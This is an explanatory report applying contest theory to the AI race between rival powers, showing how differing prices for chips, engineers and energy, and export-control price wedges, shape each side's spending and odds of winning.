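# How rival AI powers compete when each pays different prices for chips, engineers and energy

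## Rivals, inputs and prices in an AI race

An AI race is a rivalry between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence first, or to stay ahead. Most of the money goes on chips, engineers and electricity. The main rivals today are the United States and China, and they face different prices. American laboratories can buy the best chips freely, while US export controls keep many of those chips from Chinese laboratories. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Hindustan Times carried in November 2026, China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy. The writer Dan Wang gives a similar account in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). He says higher salaries help to draw Chinese researchers to America, which is some evidence that engineers cost less in China.

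Two opposite strategies seem sensible when rivals pay different prices. Each side could race where racing is cheap, with America accumulating chips and China hiring engineers. Or each could spend more on what it lacks, since a side that gets chips cheaply probably has plenty of them already, and its next dollar might do more good spent on whatever is scarce. Choosing between these strategies requires a model of the race and a careful definition of "racing where it is cheap".

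### The contest

Economists call this kind of rivalry a contest. *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as a situation in which several agents spend resources to compete for a prize, and its examples include elections, lawsuits, wars and patent races. Losers do not get back what they spent, whereas in an ordinary purchase a buyer who does not get the goods keeps the money.

The central piece of the model is the contest success function, the formula that turns both sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. The usual version goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980. If sides A and B make efforts $x_A$ and $x_B$, A wins with probability

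$$p_A = \frac{x_A^{\alpha}}{x_A^{\alpha} + x_B^{\alpha}}$$

and B wins otherwise. Suppose A's effort is 3 and B's is 2:

- with α = 1, A's chance is 3/(3 + 2), or 60 per cent;
- with α = 2, it is 9/(9 + 4), or 69 per cent.

The exponent α measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. When α is zero, all rivals have the same chance, whatever they spend. The higher α is, the more a small lead in effort improves a rival's odds.

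Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that Tullock's formula is convenient because it depends only on the ratio of the efforts, so the odds stay the same whether one counts in dollars or in cents. Formulas based on the difference between the efforts lack that property. He also cites work that derives Tullock's formula from models of patent races and innovation tournaments, which makes it easier to justify for a race between research laboratories. It is still an assumption about how effort and luck combine. Readers who doubt that an AI race has a single winner can take $p_A$ as A's share of the prize instead, since the mathematics allows both readings.

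### Several inputs

Tullock's contestants have only one thing to spend on. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, let them spend on several, each at its own price, and an AI race calls for this version. Two numbers describe each input. Its unit cost is what one side pays for one unit of it at a given quality, and this can differ between the sides. Its influence weight, written α with a subscript for the input, is how strongly the input raises the odds of winning, and this is the same for both. Multiplying the inputs together, each raised to its weight, gives a single measure of research effort, the composite effort:

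$$E = x_{\text{chips}}^{\alpha_{\text{chips}}} \times x_{\text{engineers}}^{\alpha_{\text{engineers}}}, \qquad p_A = \frac{E_A}{E_A + E_B}$$

With a weight of ½ on chips, a side that quadruples its chips doubles its composite effort and therefore its odds. If both sides quadruple their chips, the odds don't change. Electricity can be a third input with its own weight, or it can be included in the unit cost of computing, since chips can't run without it. With only one input, the model reduces to Tullock's formula, with that input's influence weight as the exponent.

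Because the formula multiplies the inputs, a side that has none of one input has a composite effort of zero. No side can race on engineers alone, so "racing where it is cheap" can at most mean relying more on the cheaper inputs. The formula also assumes how easily one input can replace another (the elasticity of substitution), which is an empirical question.

Economists of AI use a similar device outside contest theory. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could come to speed up its own development. For their estimates, they combine human researchers, AI systems doing research and the computing power for experiments into one "R&D effort aggregator", which drives progress in algorithms. They do this partly so that they can use data on past human research to learn about future AI research, and they concede that the true relation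 between researchers, AI capabilities and computing is far from obvious. Composite effort deserves the same caution because, although it is a useful number, nobody has measured it directly.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

Take two sides with the following unit costs. The prices are invented.

| Unit cost | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing | 2 | 6 |
| One engineer | 4 | 6 |
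| Cost of computing relative to an engineer | 0.5 | 1 |

Side A pays less for both computing and engineers, so it has an absolute advantage in both. Comparative advantage depends on the relative prices in the bottom row. To hire one more engineer, A must give up two units of computing, while B must give up only one. A therefore has a comparative advantage in computing, and B has one in engineers, even though B pays more for an engineer than A does.

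Price levels determine which side is the favourite, and price ratios determine what mix of inputs each side should buy. Often neither side has an absolute advantage in every input. If the price of B's engineers falls from 6 to 2, each side is cheaper in one input, which is closer to the usual picture of the United States and China. The favourite then depends on the influence weights, so knowing which side pays less for each input is not enough to tell who is ahead. If both sides spend the same total and divide it in proportion to the weights, A wins 55 per cent of the time when computing and engineers each have a weight of ½, but B wins 56 per cent of the time when computing has a weight of ¼ and engineers ¾.

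### Two meanings of specialising

This example again uses the prices in the table and weights of ½, and gives each side a budget of 120. Under the multiplicative formula, a side does best when each input's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight, whatever the prices are. So both sides spend 60 on computing and 60 on engineers. A gets 30 units of computing and 15 engineers, and B gets 10 of each.

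A power can specialise in an input by quantity without specialising in it by spending. Specialising by quantity means buying relatively more units of the input than the rival does. A has done this with computing, its cheap input, since it owns two units for every engineer and B owns one. B has likewise specialised in engineers, although it employs fewer of them than A. Specialising by spending means giving the input a larger share of the budget than the rival does, and neither side has done this.

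Suppose that A takes "race where you are cheap" as advice about where to spend, and shifts its budget to 90 on computing and 30 on engineers. It gets 45 units of computing but only 7.5 engineers. Its composite effort drops from 21.2 to 18.4, and its chance of winning from 68 to 65 per cent. A already had the benefit of cheap computing when it spent half its budget there, and spending more on computing leaves it with too few engineers.

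Under this formula, a side should buy relatively more of the input in which it has a comparative advantage, but it should not spend a larger share of its budget on it. The same pattern holds in the equilibrium that Arbatskaya and Mialon derive, where both sides spend equal amounts on each input and the quantities vary inversely with unit cost. The conclusion about quantity holds more generally. If chips and engineers are easier or harder to substitute for each other than multiplication implies, the best budget shares change, but each side should still buy relatively more of what is relatively cheap for it. A country's large stock of chips therefore does not prove that its laboratories spend too little on engineers.

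### What an input really costs

So far a "unit" has meant the same thing for both sides, but one chip can do many times the work of another. The model should therefore use the price of a given amount of computing, not the price of a chip. A common measure is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100 chip from the American designer Nvidia. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, bought about a third as much computing as a dollar spent on an H100, so a buyer who could get only H20s paid about three times as much for the same computing.

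Adjusting for price can also shrink a gap. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), compared Nvidia's H200 with the Ascend 910C, then the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei. The H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power per chip, but only about 16 per cent more per dollar. IFP gives more weight to performance per dollar than to the power of a single chip, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together. It adds that Huawei's less reliable software makes the real gap wider than the gap in specifications.

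Even a chip's quality-adjusted price depends on what the chip is used for. Processing speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference (running the finished model for users). IFP estimates that the H200 delivers 70 per cent as much processing per dollar as the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, but about the same memory speed per dollar. A side that can buy only H200s therefore has a clear price disadvantage in training but almost none in much inference work.

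These figures are rough. Epoch AI uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet and one representative price per chip. It warns that prices are especially uncertain for chips sold into restricted markets, and those prices matter most for modelling this race. Comparing whole budgets is harder still. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because the price of computing falls fast and wages do not. Two laboratories with equal budgets may therefore be making quite different research efforts.

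A list price also misleads when a buyer cannot get as much as it wants. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chips as historically cost-competitive with Western ones, but available only in lower quantities. For such cases economists use a virtual price, which Barten and Bettendorf (1995), in *Rationnement dans les systèmes de demande*, define as the price at which a buyer free to choose any amount would choose the rationed amount. Neary and Roberts applied the idea to rationed households in *The Theory of Household Behaviour under Rationing*.

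If side B can get only 5 units of computing, still at 6 each, the shortage changes how it divides its budget. Without the limit, B would spend 60 on computing at any price, so it would choose 5 units only if they cost 12 each. The virtual price is therefore 12, double the list price. But B pays only 30 for the 5 units, rather than the 60 they would cost at 12 each, so it has another 30 to spend on engineers. It ends up with 5 units of computing and 15 engineers, and three-quarters of its budget goes on engineers, the input in which it has a comparative advantage. A shortage can therefore make a side specialise in its spending where a high price alone would not.

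The United States faces shortages too. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) describes American data centres that can wait years for the grid connections and transmission lines they need. If a company's chips sit idle while it waits for a connection, its real cost of power is higher than the electricity tariff.

### Countries as single players

Treating the United States and China as one player each is a simplification, because neither country has one budget or one price list. Google designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make, while an American laboratory that buys from Nvidia also pays Nvidia's margin. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e chip yields nearly six times as much computing as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, partly because Google doesn't pay that margin. In China, the state also affects what laboratories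 pay. Wang observes in Freedom Frequency that they have to work around prohibitions from Beijing as well as Washington, because Beijing wants them to buy domestic chips. Chinese policy therefore accounts for part of the high price of computing in China, which a single player trying only to win at the lowest cost would avoid.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, objects to comparing national totals of computing power. Harithas argues that the outcome depends on whether China can concentrate enough computing in at least one laboratory to match the best American one. On this view, the competition is between leading laboratories, and a country with far fewer chips overall could still have a strong one. Harithas expects China to pool its chips for this purpose. If it does, the single-player model will fit China better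 than it fits the United States, where several laboratories bid against each other for the same chips and people.

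## How two rivals spend when each pays different prices

The earlier example fixed each side's budget at 120 and covered only how to divide it. In a race, each side also chooses its budget, and the right size depends on what the rival spends. Arbatskaya and Mialon solve for both decisions at once.

Their two sides compete for a prize worth $v$ to each of them. In an AI race, $v$ would be whatever the lead brings in profits or military power, counted in the same money as the costs. Side A buys $x_{Ak}$ units of input $k$, which has influence weight $\alpha_k$, at a constant unit cost $c_{Ak}$, and B pays $c_{Bk}$. A's payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus everything it spends:

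$$\pi_A = \frac{E_A}{E_A + E_B}\,v - \sum_k c_{Ak}x_{Ak}, \qquad E_A = \prod_k x_{Ak}^{\alpha_k}$$

The sign ∏ means the terms for all the inputs are multiplied together. B's payoff has the same form. Both sides know all the prices and weights, and choose their quantities at the same time. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

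Arbatskaya and Mialon derive the multiplicative formula from a list of assumptions. The most important, noted earlier, is that the odds don't change if both sides multiply their use of one input by the same factor. Together with some milder conditions, such as that more of an input never hurts, this leaves no other way to combine the inputs. Someone who thinks that doubling the engineers on both sides would favour the side with more chips has to reject that assumption, and therefore the formula. Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, rejects the assumption because multiplication makes every input indispensable, and adds the inputs instead. Other ways of combining inputs can change the advice, as the next section explains.

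### The cheapest mix

The problem is easiest to solve in two steps. Each side first finds the cheapest way to produce any given amount of composite effort, then decides how much to produce. Lagerlöf (2017), in *Hybrid All-Pay and Winner-Pay Contests*, uses the same method for contests with two kinds of spending and explains that it is appealing because each contestant has only one number left to choose in the second step.

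A mix is cheapest when the last dollar spent on every input does the same amount of good. Under the multiplicative formula, 1 per cent more of input $k$ raises composite effort by $\alpha_k$ per cent. That extra 1 per cent costs 1 per cent of what the side already spends on the input. The gain per dollar is therefore proportional to the weight divided by current spending, and it is equal across inputs only if spending is proportional to the weights. Writing $M_A$ for A's total spending and $\alpha$ for the sum of all the weights,

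$$c_{Ak}x_{Ak} = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha}\,M_A$$

No price appears on the right-hand side, which is why both sides in the earlier example split their budgets evenly. Putting these quantities back into the formula for composite effort gives

$$E_A = M_A^{\alpha} \times \prod_k \left(\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha\, c_{Ak}}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

which is A's budget raised to the total weight, times a number that depends on the weights and on A's prices. All of A's prices now sit in that one number.

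### The contest that remains

Dividing B's composite effort by A's gives B's odds of winning:

$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} = \Theta \left(\frac{M_B}{M_A}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \Theta = \prod_k \left(\frac{c_{Ak}}{c_{Bk}}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

Arbatskaya and Mialon call Θ side B's overall strength. It equals B's odds of winning when both sides spend the same total, so B is the favourite if Θ is above 1 and A if it is below 1. Each input contributes the ratio of A's price to B's, and inputs with larger weights count for more. In the earlier example, A paid 2 for computing and 4 for an engineer, B paid 6 for each, and both weights were ½. Θ is then the square root of 2/6 × 4/6, or 0.47, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.47, or 68 per cent, as found before.

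Only the two totals remain to be settled. Suppose A raises its budget by 1 per cent. Its odds rise by α per cent, and its chance of winning rises by $\alpha p_A p_B$ percentage points. The extra chance is worth that many hundredths of the prize, and the extra spending costs a hundredth of A's budget. A should go on spending until the two are equal, which happens at

$$M_A = \alpha\, v\, p_A\, p_B$$

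B's calculation is the same with the letters swapped, and swapping the letters does not change the right-hand side. So $M_B = M_A$. With equal budgets B's odds are simply Θ, and the rest follows:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+\Theta}, \qquad c_{Ak}x_{Ak} = c_{Bk}x_{Bk} = \alpha_k v\,\frac{\Theta}{(1+\Theta)^2}$$

Both sides spend the same total and divide it in the same way, even if one pays three times as much as the other for chips and one is a strong favourite. They divide it in the same way because prices dropped out in the first step. Their totals are equal because any chance of winning that one side gains, the other loses, so a 1 per cent rise in either side's budget shifts the probability by the same amount. If one side had the smaller budget, that 1 per cent rise would cost it less, and it would have reason to keep spending until it caught up.

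The equal total is an old result. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, credit it to a 1959 paper by Mills on competition in promotion. In their own model, the contestants face the same costs but differ in how much their effort counts, and they too spend equal amounts. A laboratory that gets 20 per cent more composite effort from the same chips and engineers has its odds multiplied by 1.2, as it would with an equivalent price advantage. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) derives an equilibrium for two players with different costs who fight several separate battles. Each player's effort in a battle is inversely proportional to its unit cost, so both spend the same amount on that battle.

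Even though each side now chooses its own budget, both spend the same amount on each input. A therefore gets $c_{Bk}/c_{Ak}$ times as many units of input $k$ as B, so the two sides specialise in the quantities they buy but not in their spending. The odds depend only on A's prices relative to B's. If the price of chips doubled for both sides, each would buy half as many, and their budgets and chances would stay the same.

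### An example with chips, engineers and energy

Let the prize be worth 100, and let the weights be 0.5 for chips, 0.3 for engineers and 0.2 for energy. A pays 1 for a unit of chips, 2 for an engineer and 1.5 for a unit of energy. B pays 1 for each. All the numbers are invented. B has no advantage in chips, but its cheaper engineers and energy give it an overall strength of

$$\Theta = 1^{0.5} \times 2^{0.3} \times 1.5^{0.2} = 1.34$$

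so A wins with probability 1/2.34, or 0.43. Engineers account for most of B's lead, since they contribute a factor of 1.23 and energy only 1.08.

Now suppose that export controls triple the price B pays for chips. Θ falls to 0.77, and A's probability of winning rises to 0.56.

| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
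| Spending on chips | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Spending on engineers | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Spending on energy | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Units of chips | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Engineers | 3.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Units of energy | 3.3 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

B's budget looks almost the same after the controls as before. B still spends half its money on chips, but it now gets 4.1 units where A gets 12.3. A now has 3.3 units of chips per engineer and B has about 0.6, a sixfold difference that comes entirely from prices. Someone who counted only chips and engineers might conclude that B had chosen to favor engineers, while someone who saw only the budgets would miss the effect of the controls.

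When chips become more expensive for B, it keeps the same split of spending between chips and engineers. Chips also become scarcer for B, which makes each one more valuable to it, and under the multiplicative formula this rise in value exactly offsets the rise in price.

Total spending also barely changes, because the controls turn a modest lead for B into a modest lead for A. A price rise of a different size could change the total noticeably. A's expected payoff rises from 18.3 to 31.9, and B's falls from 32.7 to 18.9.

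### What a price wedge does to the odds

The example is one case of a simple rule. If a policy multiplies B's chip price by $t$, the chip term in Θ falls by a factor of $t^{\alpha_{\text{chips}}}$ and nothing else in Θ changes. The wedge therefore divides B's odds of winning by $t^{\alpha_{\text{chips}}}$. In the example this is the square root of 3, or 1.73, which takes B's odds from 1.34 to 0.77. How much a given wedge achieves depends heavily on the weight of chips:

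| Chip price multiplied by | B's odds divided by, if the weight of chips is ¼ | ½ | ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.73 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 3.16 | 5.62 |

Nobody has measured that weight for frontier AI, and the table shows that the rival's odds depend heavily on it. If the weight is ¼, a price ten times as high cuts the rival's odds by less than half, but if it is ¾, a price three times as high cuts them by more than half.

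Under the rule, it makes no difference whether chips were cheap or expensive for B before the wedge, or whether B relies more on chips or on engineers. In the example, B's advantage over A is greatest in engineers, but tripling the wages B pays them would divide its odds by only 1.39 because engineers have the smaller weight. For a given proportional rise in price, the best target is the input with the largest influence weight, which under this formula also takes the largest share of the rival's budget.

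A can get the same improvement by lowering its own costs, because its odds depend only on the ratio of its costs to B's. Halving what A pays for engineers, from 2 to 1, would multiply its odds by 1.23. A would have to raise B's chip price by 52 per cent to get the same effect. A country could use this kind of comparison to weigh easier immigration for engineers against stricter export controls, if it knew the weights.

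The rule applies to the odds, so its effect on the chance of winning depends on how close the race is. Dividing the odds by 1.73 lowers a side's chance from 50 per cent to 37, but a side that starts at 90 per cent drops only to 84.

Export controls are the obvious real example of a price wedge. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes American chip restrictions as raising both the cost and the uncertainty of developing AI in China. The restrictions targeted computing for frontier AI in October 2022 and tightened over the next two years. The model can represent the higher cost as a value of $t$, but it can't represent the uncertainty, because both sides know every price when they choose. No single value of $t$ describes well the problem of a laboratory that cannot tell whether its next order of chips will arrive. The same paper reports that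 Chinese developers responded with AI systems that need less computing, which is a gain in effectiveness in the model's terms. If B got 1.73 times as much composite effort from the same inputs, it would completely offset a threefold chip price.

### When the rivals do not spend the same

Actual rivals in AI do not have equal budgets, which looks like a serious objection to a model that predicts that they will. The prediction depends on the assumption that both sides value the prize equally. Let A value it at $v_A$ and B at $v_B$. The reasoning about a 1 per cent rise in the budget goes through as before, except that each side now counts its gain at its own valuation:

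$$M_A = \alpha\, v_A\, p_A\, p_B, \qquad M_B = \alpha\, v_B\, p_A\, p_B$$

Total spending is then proportional to the value of the prize, so a side that values the prize twice as highly spends twice as much. The division of the budget stays the same, because it comes from the first step, which doesn't depend on the prize. B's odds become $\Theta (v_B/v_A)^{\alpha}$.

With the original prices of the example, suppose A values the prize at 200 and B at 100. A spends 48 and B spends 24, and each puts half of its budget into chips. A's chance of winning is now 60 per cent, although B still has the lower prices. Doubling the value A places on the prize has halved B's odds. A wedge would have to quadruple B's chip price to do the same. If B's government responds to export controls by deciding that AI matters twice as much, B's extra spending will offset a quadrupling of its chip price.

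This answer to the objection means that total budgets cannot test the model. Nobody can observe what the lead in AI is worth to a government, so one can explain any ratio of budgets by choosing the valuations to fit. The share of each budget spent on each input can still test the model. If Chinese laboratories pay much more for computing than American ones and still spend about the same share of their budgets on it, the multiplicative formula looks right. If the shares differ a lot, either the formula is wrong or something else is affecting them, such as a limit on how many chips Chinese laboratories can buy at any price.

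Budgets may also be unequal because a laboratory that wants to spend more cannot raise the money from its investors or its government. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, similarly models the race to artificial general intelligence with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the present model, fixing both budgets removes the second step of the solution but leaves the first. Each side still divides its money in proportion to the weights, B's odds are still $\Theta (M_B/M_A)^{\alpha}$, and a wedge still divides them by $t^{\alpha_{\text{chips}}}$. Fixed budgets can therefore change the result that both sides spend the same total, but not the equal shares or the effect of a wedge.

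### When the solution exists

In the equilibrium described so far, each side settles on one definite plan, called a pure strategy. Whether such an equilibrium exists depends on the total weight α. A side that doubles all its inputs multiplies its odds by $2^{\alpha}$, so α measures how strongly the race rewards scale.

If α is 1 or less, there is always exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium. The worked example has α = 1. If α is between 1 and 2, Arbatskaya and Mialon find that a pure-strategy equilibrium requires Θ to lie between α − 1 and 1/(α − 1). Häfner and Nöldeke give an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret, which is that the favourite's chance of winning must be at most 1/α, or two-thirds when α = 1.5.

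The reason is that an underdog can always spend nothing. If every weight in the example is raised by half (to 0.75, 0.45 and 0.3) and the wedge multiplies B's chip price by ten, the formulas give A a 78 per cent chance, which is above the limit, and B an expected payoff of −3.8. B would do better to stay out. But then A would need only a token effort to win, and against a token effort B would do better to come back in. No pair of definite plans is therefore stable. Each side has to keep the other guessing by choosing its effort at random from some range, which economists call a mixed strategy.

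The simple formulas can thus fail when the cost gap is large enough. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* contains a similar result for its separate battles. When their combined weight is above 1, a sufficiently large cost gap leaves no equilibrium in pure strategies. When α is above 2, even equal rivals have no such equilibrium, but *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that they have a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies. If a modest lead in AI research effort nearly guarantees victory, α is high and the formulas in this section are a poor guide.

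### Rising prices, more rivals and time

Constant unit costs are a doubtful assumption for engineers, since a country that tries to hire many more of them will probably have to pay more for each. The model is fairly easy to adjust for this. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* shows that when the cost of effort rises as a power of the amount, the contest is equivalent to one with constant unit costs and a smaller exponent. The same substitution works for each input here. If the cost of hiring $x$ engineers grows in proportion to $x^{1.5}$ for both rivals, we divide the weight on engineers by 1.5, from 0.3 to 0.2, and solve the model as before. Engineers then take a smaller share of both budgets, and a difference in their price has less effect on the odds.

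With more than two rivals, laboratories with different costs no longer spend equal amounts. In a race between three laboratories with α = 1 and a common prize, each spends $v\,p\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is its own chance of winning. If two of them have unit costs of 1 and the third has 1.5, their chances are 43, 43 and 14 per cent. For a prize of 100, the first two spend 24.5 each and the third spends 12.2. All three still divide their budgets in the same proportions, but the laboratory with higher costs now also has a smaller budget.

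*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) finds that one of three players drops out if its ratio of unit cost to the value it places on the prize exceeds the sum of the other two players' ratios. A laboratory with a ratio of 3 would spend nothing against two rivals with ratios of 1. Against only one of them, it would match its rival's spending and win a quarter of the time. So if the American side is several competing laboratories, a gap in chip prices might push a Chinese laboratory out of the race, whereas in the two-player model with the same ratios, it would keep competing with worse odds.

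The model also ignores timing, although some inputs take much longer to put in place than others. A power station or a data centre takes years to build, and a rival can watch it go up before deciding how many people to hire. In *Dynamic Multi-Activity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2012), both sides choose their long-run inputs first, observe each other's choices, and then choose their short-run inputs. Total spending is always lower than when they choose everything at once. Solving the model in that order also shows that the favourite outspends its rival on long-run inputs. By extending its lead early, the favourite makes the later stage more one-sided, so both sides spend less on it. The underdog has the opposite incentive, because catching up would make the later stage more expensive. The two sides therefore have identical budgets only if neither can commit first.

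Growth in computing power can also limit how long a chip shortage delays a laboratory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories whose chances depend on when they reach a very advanced AI. In its calibration, which is a scenario and not a forecast, computing power doubles every six months, and a laboratory that puts half of its computing into research arrives after 18 months. Halving that share delays arrival only to 22.1 months, because the slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more computing than the faster one had. Gan's formula multiplies the share by the total amount of computing, so a laboratory with half as much computing throughout would also arrive about four months late. One with a third as much, like B after its chip price triples, would take 24.7 months, a delay of nearly seven.

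How much those seven months would reduce B's chance of winning the prize depends on how sharply an earlier date improves the odds. Gan assumes a value for this rather than measuring it, choosing the level at which racing laboratories would put half of their computing into research. The static model has no separate terms for the delay and its effect on the odds, so its single weight on chips has to cover both.

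## When a side should specialise in its cheap input

Under the multiplicative formula, prices don't affect how a side should divide its budget. That result depends on the formula's built-in assumption about how well engineers can make up for missing chips. Economists who want to vary that assumption use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which has an extra parameter for it.

### Letting one input replace another

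In the CES formula, composite effort is

$$E = \left(\sum_k a_k\, x_k^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weights $a_k$ add up to 1 and give the relative importance of each input. Doubling every input doubles $E$, so the exponent α in the contest success function now sets the reward for scale. A wins with probability $E_A^{\alpha}/(E_A^{\alpha}+E_B^{\alpha})$, where α is the total weight, as before.

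The new number, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1 per cent more expensive relative to engineers, a cost-minimising side uses σ per cent fewer chips per engineer. When σ is 1, the formula becomes multiplication again, with $a_k$ equal to $\alpha_k/\alpha$. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. As σ nears 0, a side needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry. As σ grows without limit, composite effort becomes a weighted sum, and a side can use either input alone.

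In the cheapest mix, the last dollar still does equal good wherever a side spends it. This gives input $k$ the budget share

$$s_k = \frac{a_k^{\sigma}\, c_k^{1-\sigma}}{\sum_j a_j^{\sigma}\, c_j^{1-\sigma}}$$

and one unit of composite effort costs

$$C = \left(\sum_k a_k^{\sigma}\, c_k^{1-\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

A side with budget $M$ therefore gets $M/C$ units of composite effort. Since $C$ contains all of its prices, each side again has only its total budget left to choose, and B's odds are

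$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} = \Theta\left(\frac{M_B}{M_A}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \Theta = \left(\frac{C_A}{C_B}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This is the equation from the multiplicative model with a different Θ, so the results about total budgets still hold. The two sides may now divide their budgets differently.

### Where the money should go

Suppose chips and engineers have equal weights and α is 1. A pays 1 for each, and B pays 3 for a chip and 1 for an engineer. A splits its budget evenly whatever σ is, but B's best split depends heavily on σ:

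| σ | Share of B's budget spent on chips | B's chips per engineer | B's unit cost of composite effort (A's = 1) | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 15% | 0.06 | 1.40 | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.33 | 1.73 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.58 | 1.87 | 35% |
| near 0 | 75% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

Under the multiplicative formula, the extra value of scarcer chips exactly offsets their higher price. If engineers are good substitutes for chips, the scarcity matters little and B moves its money to engineers. If B has to buy a chip for every engineer it hires, it spends three of every four dollars on chips.

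A side should give its cheap input a larger share of its budget than its rival does only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it should give the larger share to the input that is expensive for it. "Cheap" here means that the side has a comparative advantage in the input.

The earlier advice about quantity still holds in every row except the last, where both sides have one chip per engineer. A laboratory with many engineers and few chips may therefore be right to spend most of its money on chips.

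### How σ changes the effect of a price wedge

Suppose export controls raise B's chip price by 1 per cent. If chips take up half of B's budget, its unit cost of composite effort rises by half a per cent, and with α = 1 its odds fall by half a per cent. B can rearrange its purchases in response, but for a small price change this saves almost nothing, because the last dollar spent on chips was already adding as much effort as the last dollar spent on engineers. In general, a small rise in the price of one input lowers the rival's odds in proportion to that input's share of the rival's budget.

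We can therefore estimate the effect of a small wedge from a laboratory's accounts without knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same link between cost shares and output for AI research. They add that even if a firm chooses its inputs imperfectly, its spending still shows what it believes each input is worth. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing made up the rest, a 1 per cent rise in the price of computing would raise the cost of composite effort by about two-thirds of a per cent.

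For a large wedge σ matters a great deal, because the budget share changes as the price rises. If B starts from A's prices, so that chips take half its budget, the wedge divides B's odds by these amounts:

| Chip price multiplied by | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 3.16 | 4.33 | 5.50 |
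| no chips at any price | 1.55 | B cannot compete | B cannot compete | B cannot compete |

The first 1 per cent rise in the chip price lowers B's odds by the same amount in every column. Once the price has tripled, a further 1 per cent rise lowers them by 0.75 per cent if σ is near 0, but by only 0.15 per cent if σ is 2.58, because B has by then moved most of its money out of chips. Each further tightening of export controls therefore does less damage than the last when σ is above 1, and more when it is below 1. With σ at 2.58, tripling the chip price does nearly three-quarters of the damage of a complete ban.

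This changes the earlier advice about which input to tax. For a small percentage rise in price, the best target is the input that takes the largest share of the rival's budget at the time. With equal weights, that is the rival's cheaper input if σ is above 1 and its more expensive input if σ is below 1. If B's chips already cost 3 and σ is 2.58, raising its engineers' wages by 1 per cent would hurt it more than five times as much as raising its chip price by another 1 per cent.

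### When to drop an input altogether

With the CES formula, a side always buys some of every input as long as σ is finite. At σ = 5, B would still spend about 1 per cent of its budget on chips. A side should specialise completely only if the inputs are perfect substitutes, so that composite effort is $\sum_k a_k x_k$. It should then buy only the input with the highest ratio of weight to price.

Even then, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the rivals choose different inputs. In the report's first example, a unit of computing cost A half as much as an engineer, while for B the two cost the same. If a unit of computing did three-quarters of the work of an engineer, A would buy only computing and B only engineers. If it did the work of two engineers, both would buy only computing, even though B's comparative advantage is in engineers. The rivals specialise in opposite inputs only if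 the ratio of the weights lies between their price ratios.

Hausken allows for cases between these extremes. In his additive contests, composite effort is the sum of terms $d_k x_k^{m_k}$, where $d_k$ scales an input's impact and an exponent $m_k$ below 1 means each further unit adds less. He solves the case where one input has an exponent of 1 and the others have lower exponents. For example, let composite effort be the number of chips plus the square root of the number of engineers. The prize is 100, and each unit of input costs 1, except B's chips, which cost $c$ each.

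In Hausken's solution, B then wins with probability $1/(1+c)$ as long as it buys any chips. At a chip price of 3, B buys 4.75 units of chips and 2.25 of engineers and wins a quarter of the time. As the price rises, B replaces chips with engineers, until at about 5.2 it buys no chips and wins 16 per cent of the time. Any higher price has the same effect on B as a complete ban.

The wage of B's engineers doesn't appear in that formula. While B is still buying chips, a higher wage makes it hire fewer engineers and buy more chips, and its composite effort stays the same. B has a lower payoff but the same chance of winning. Raising the price of one of a rival's inputs can therefore leave the odds unchanged if the rival can buy more of another input at a constant price.

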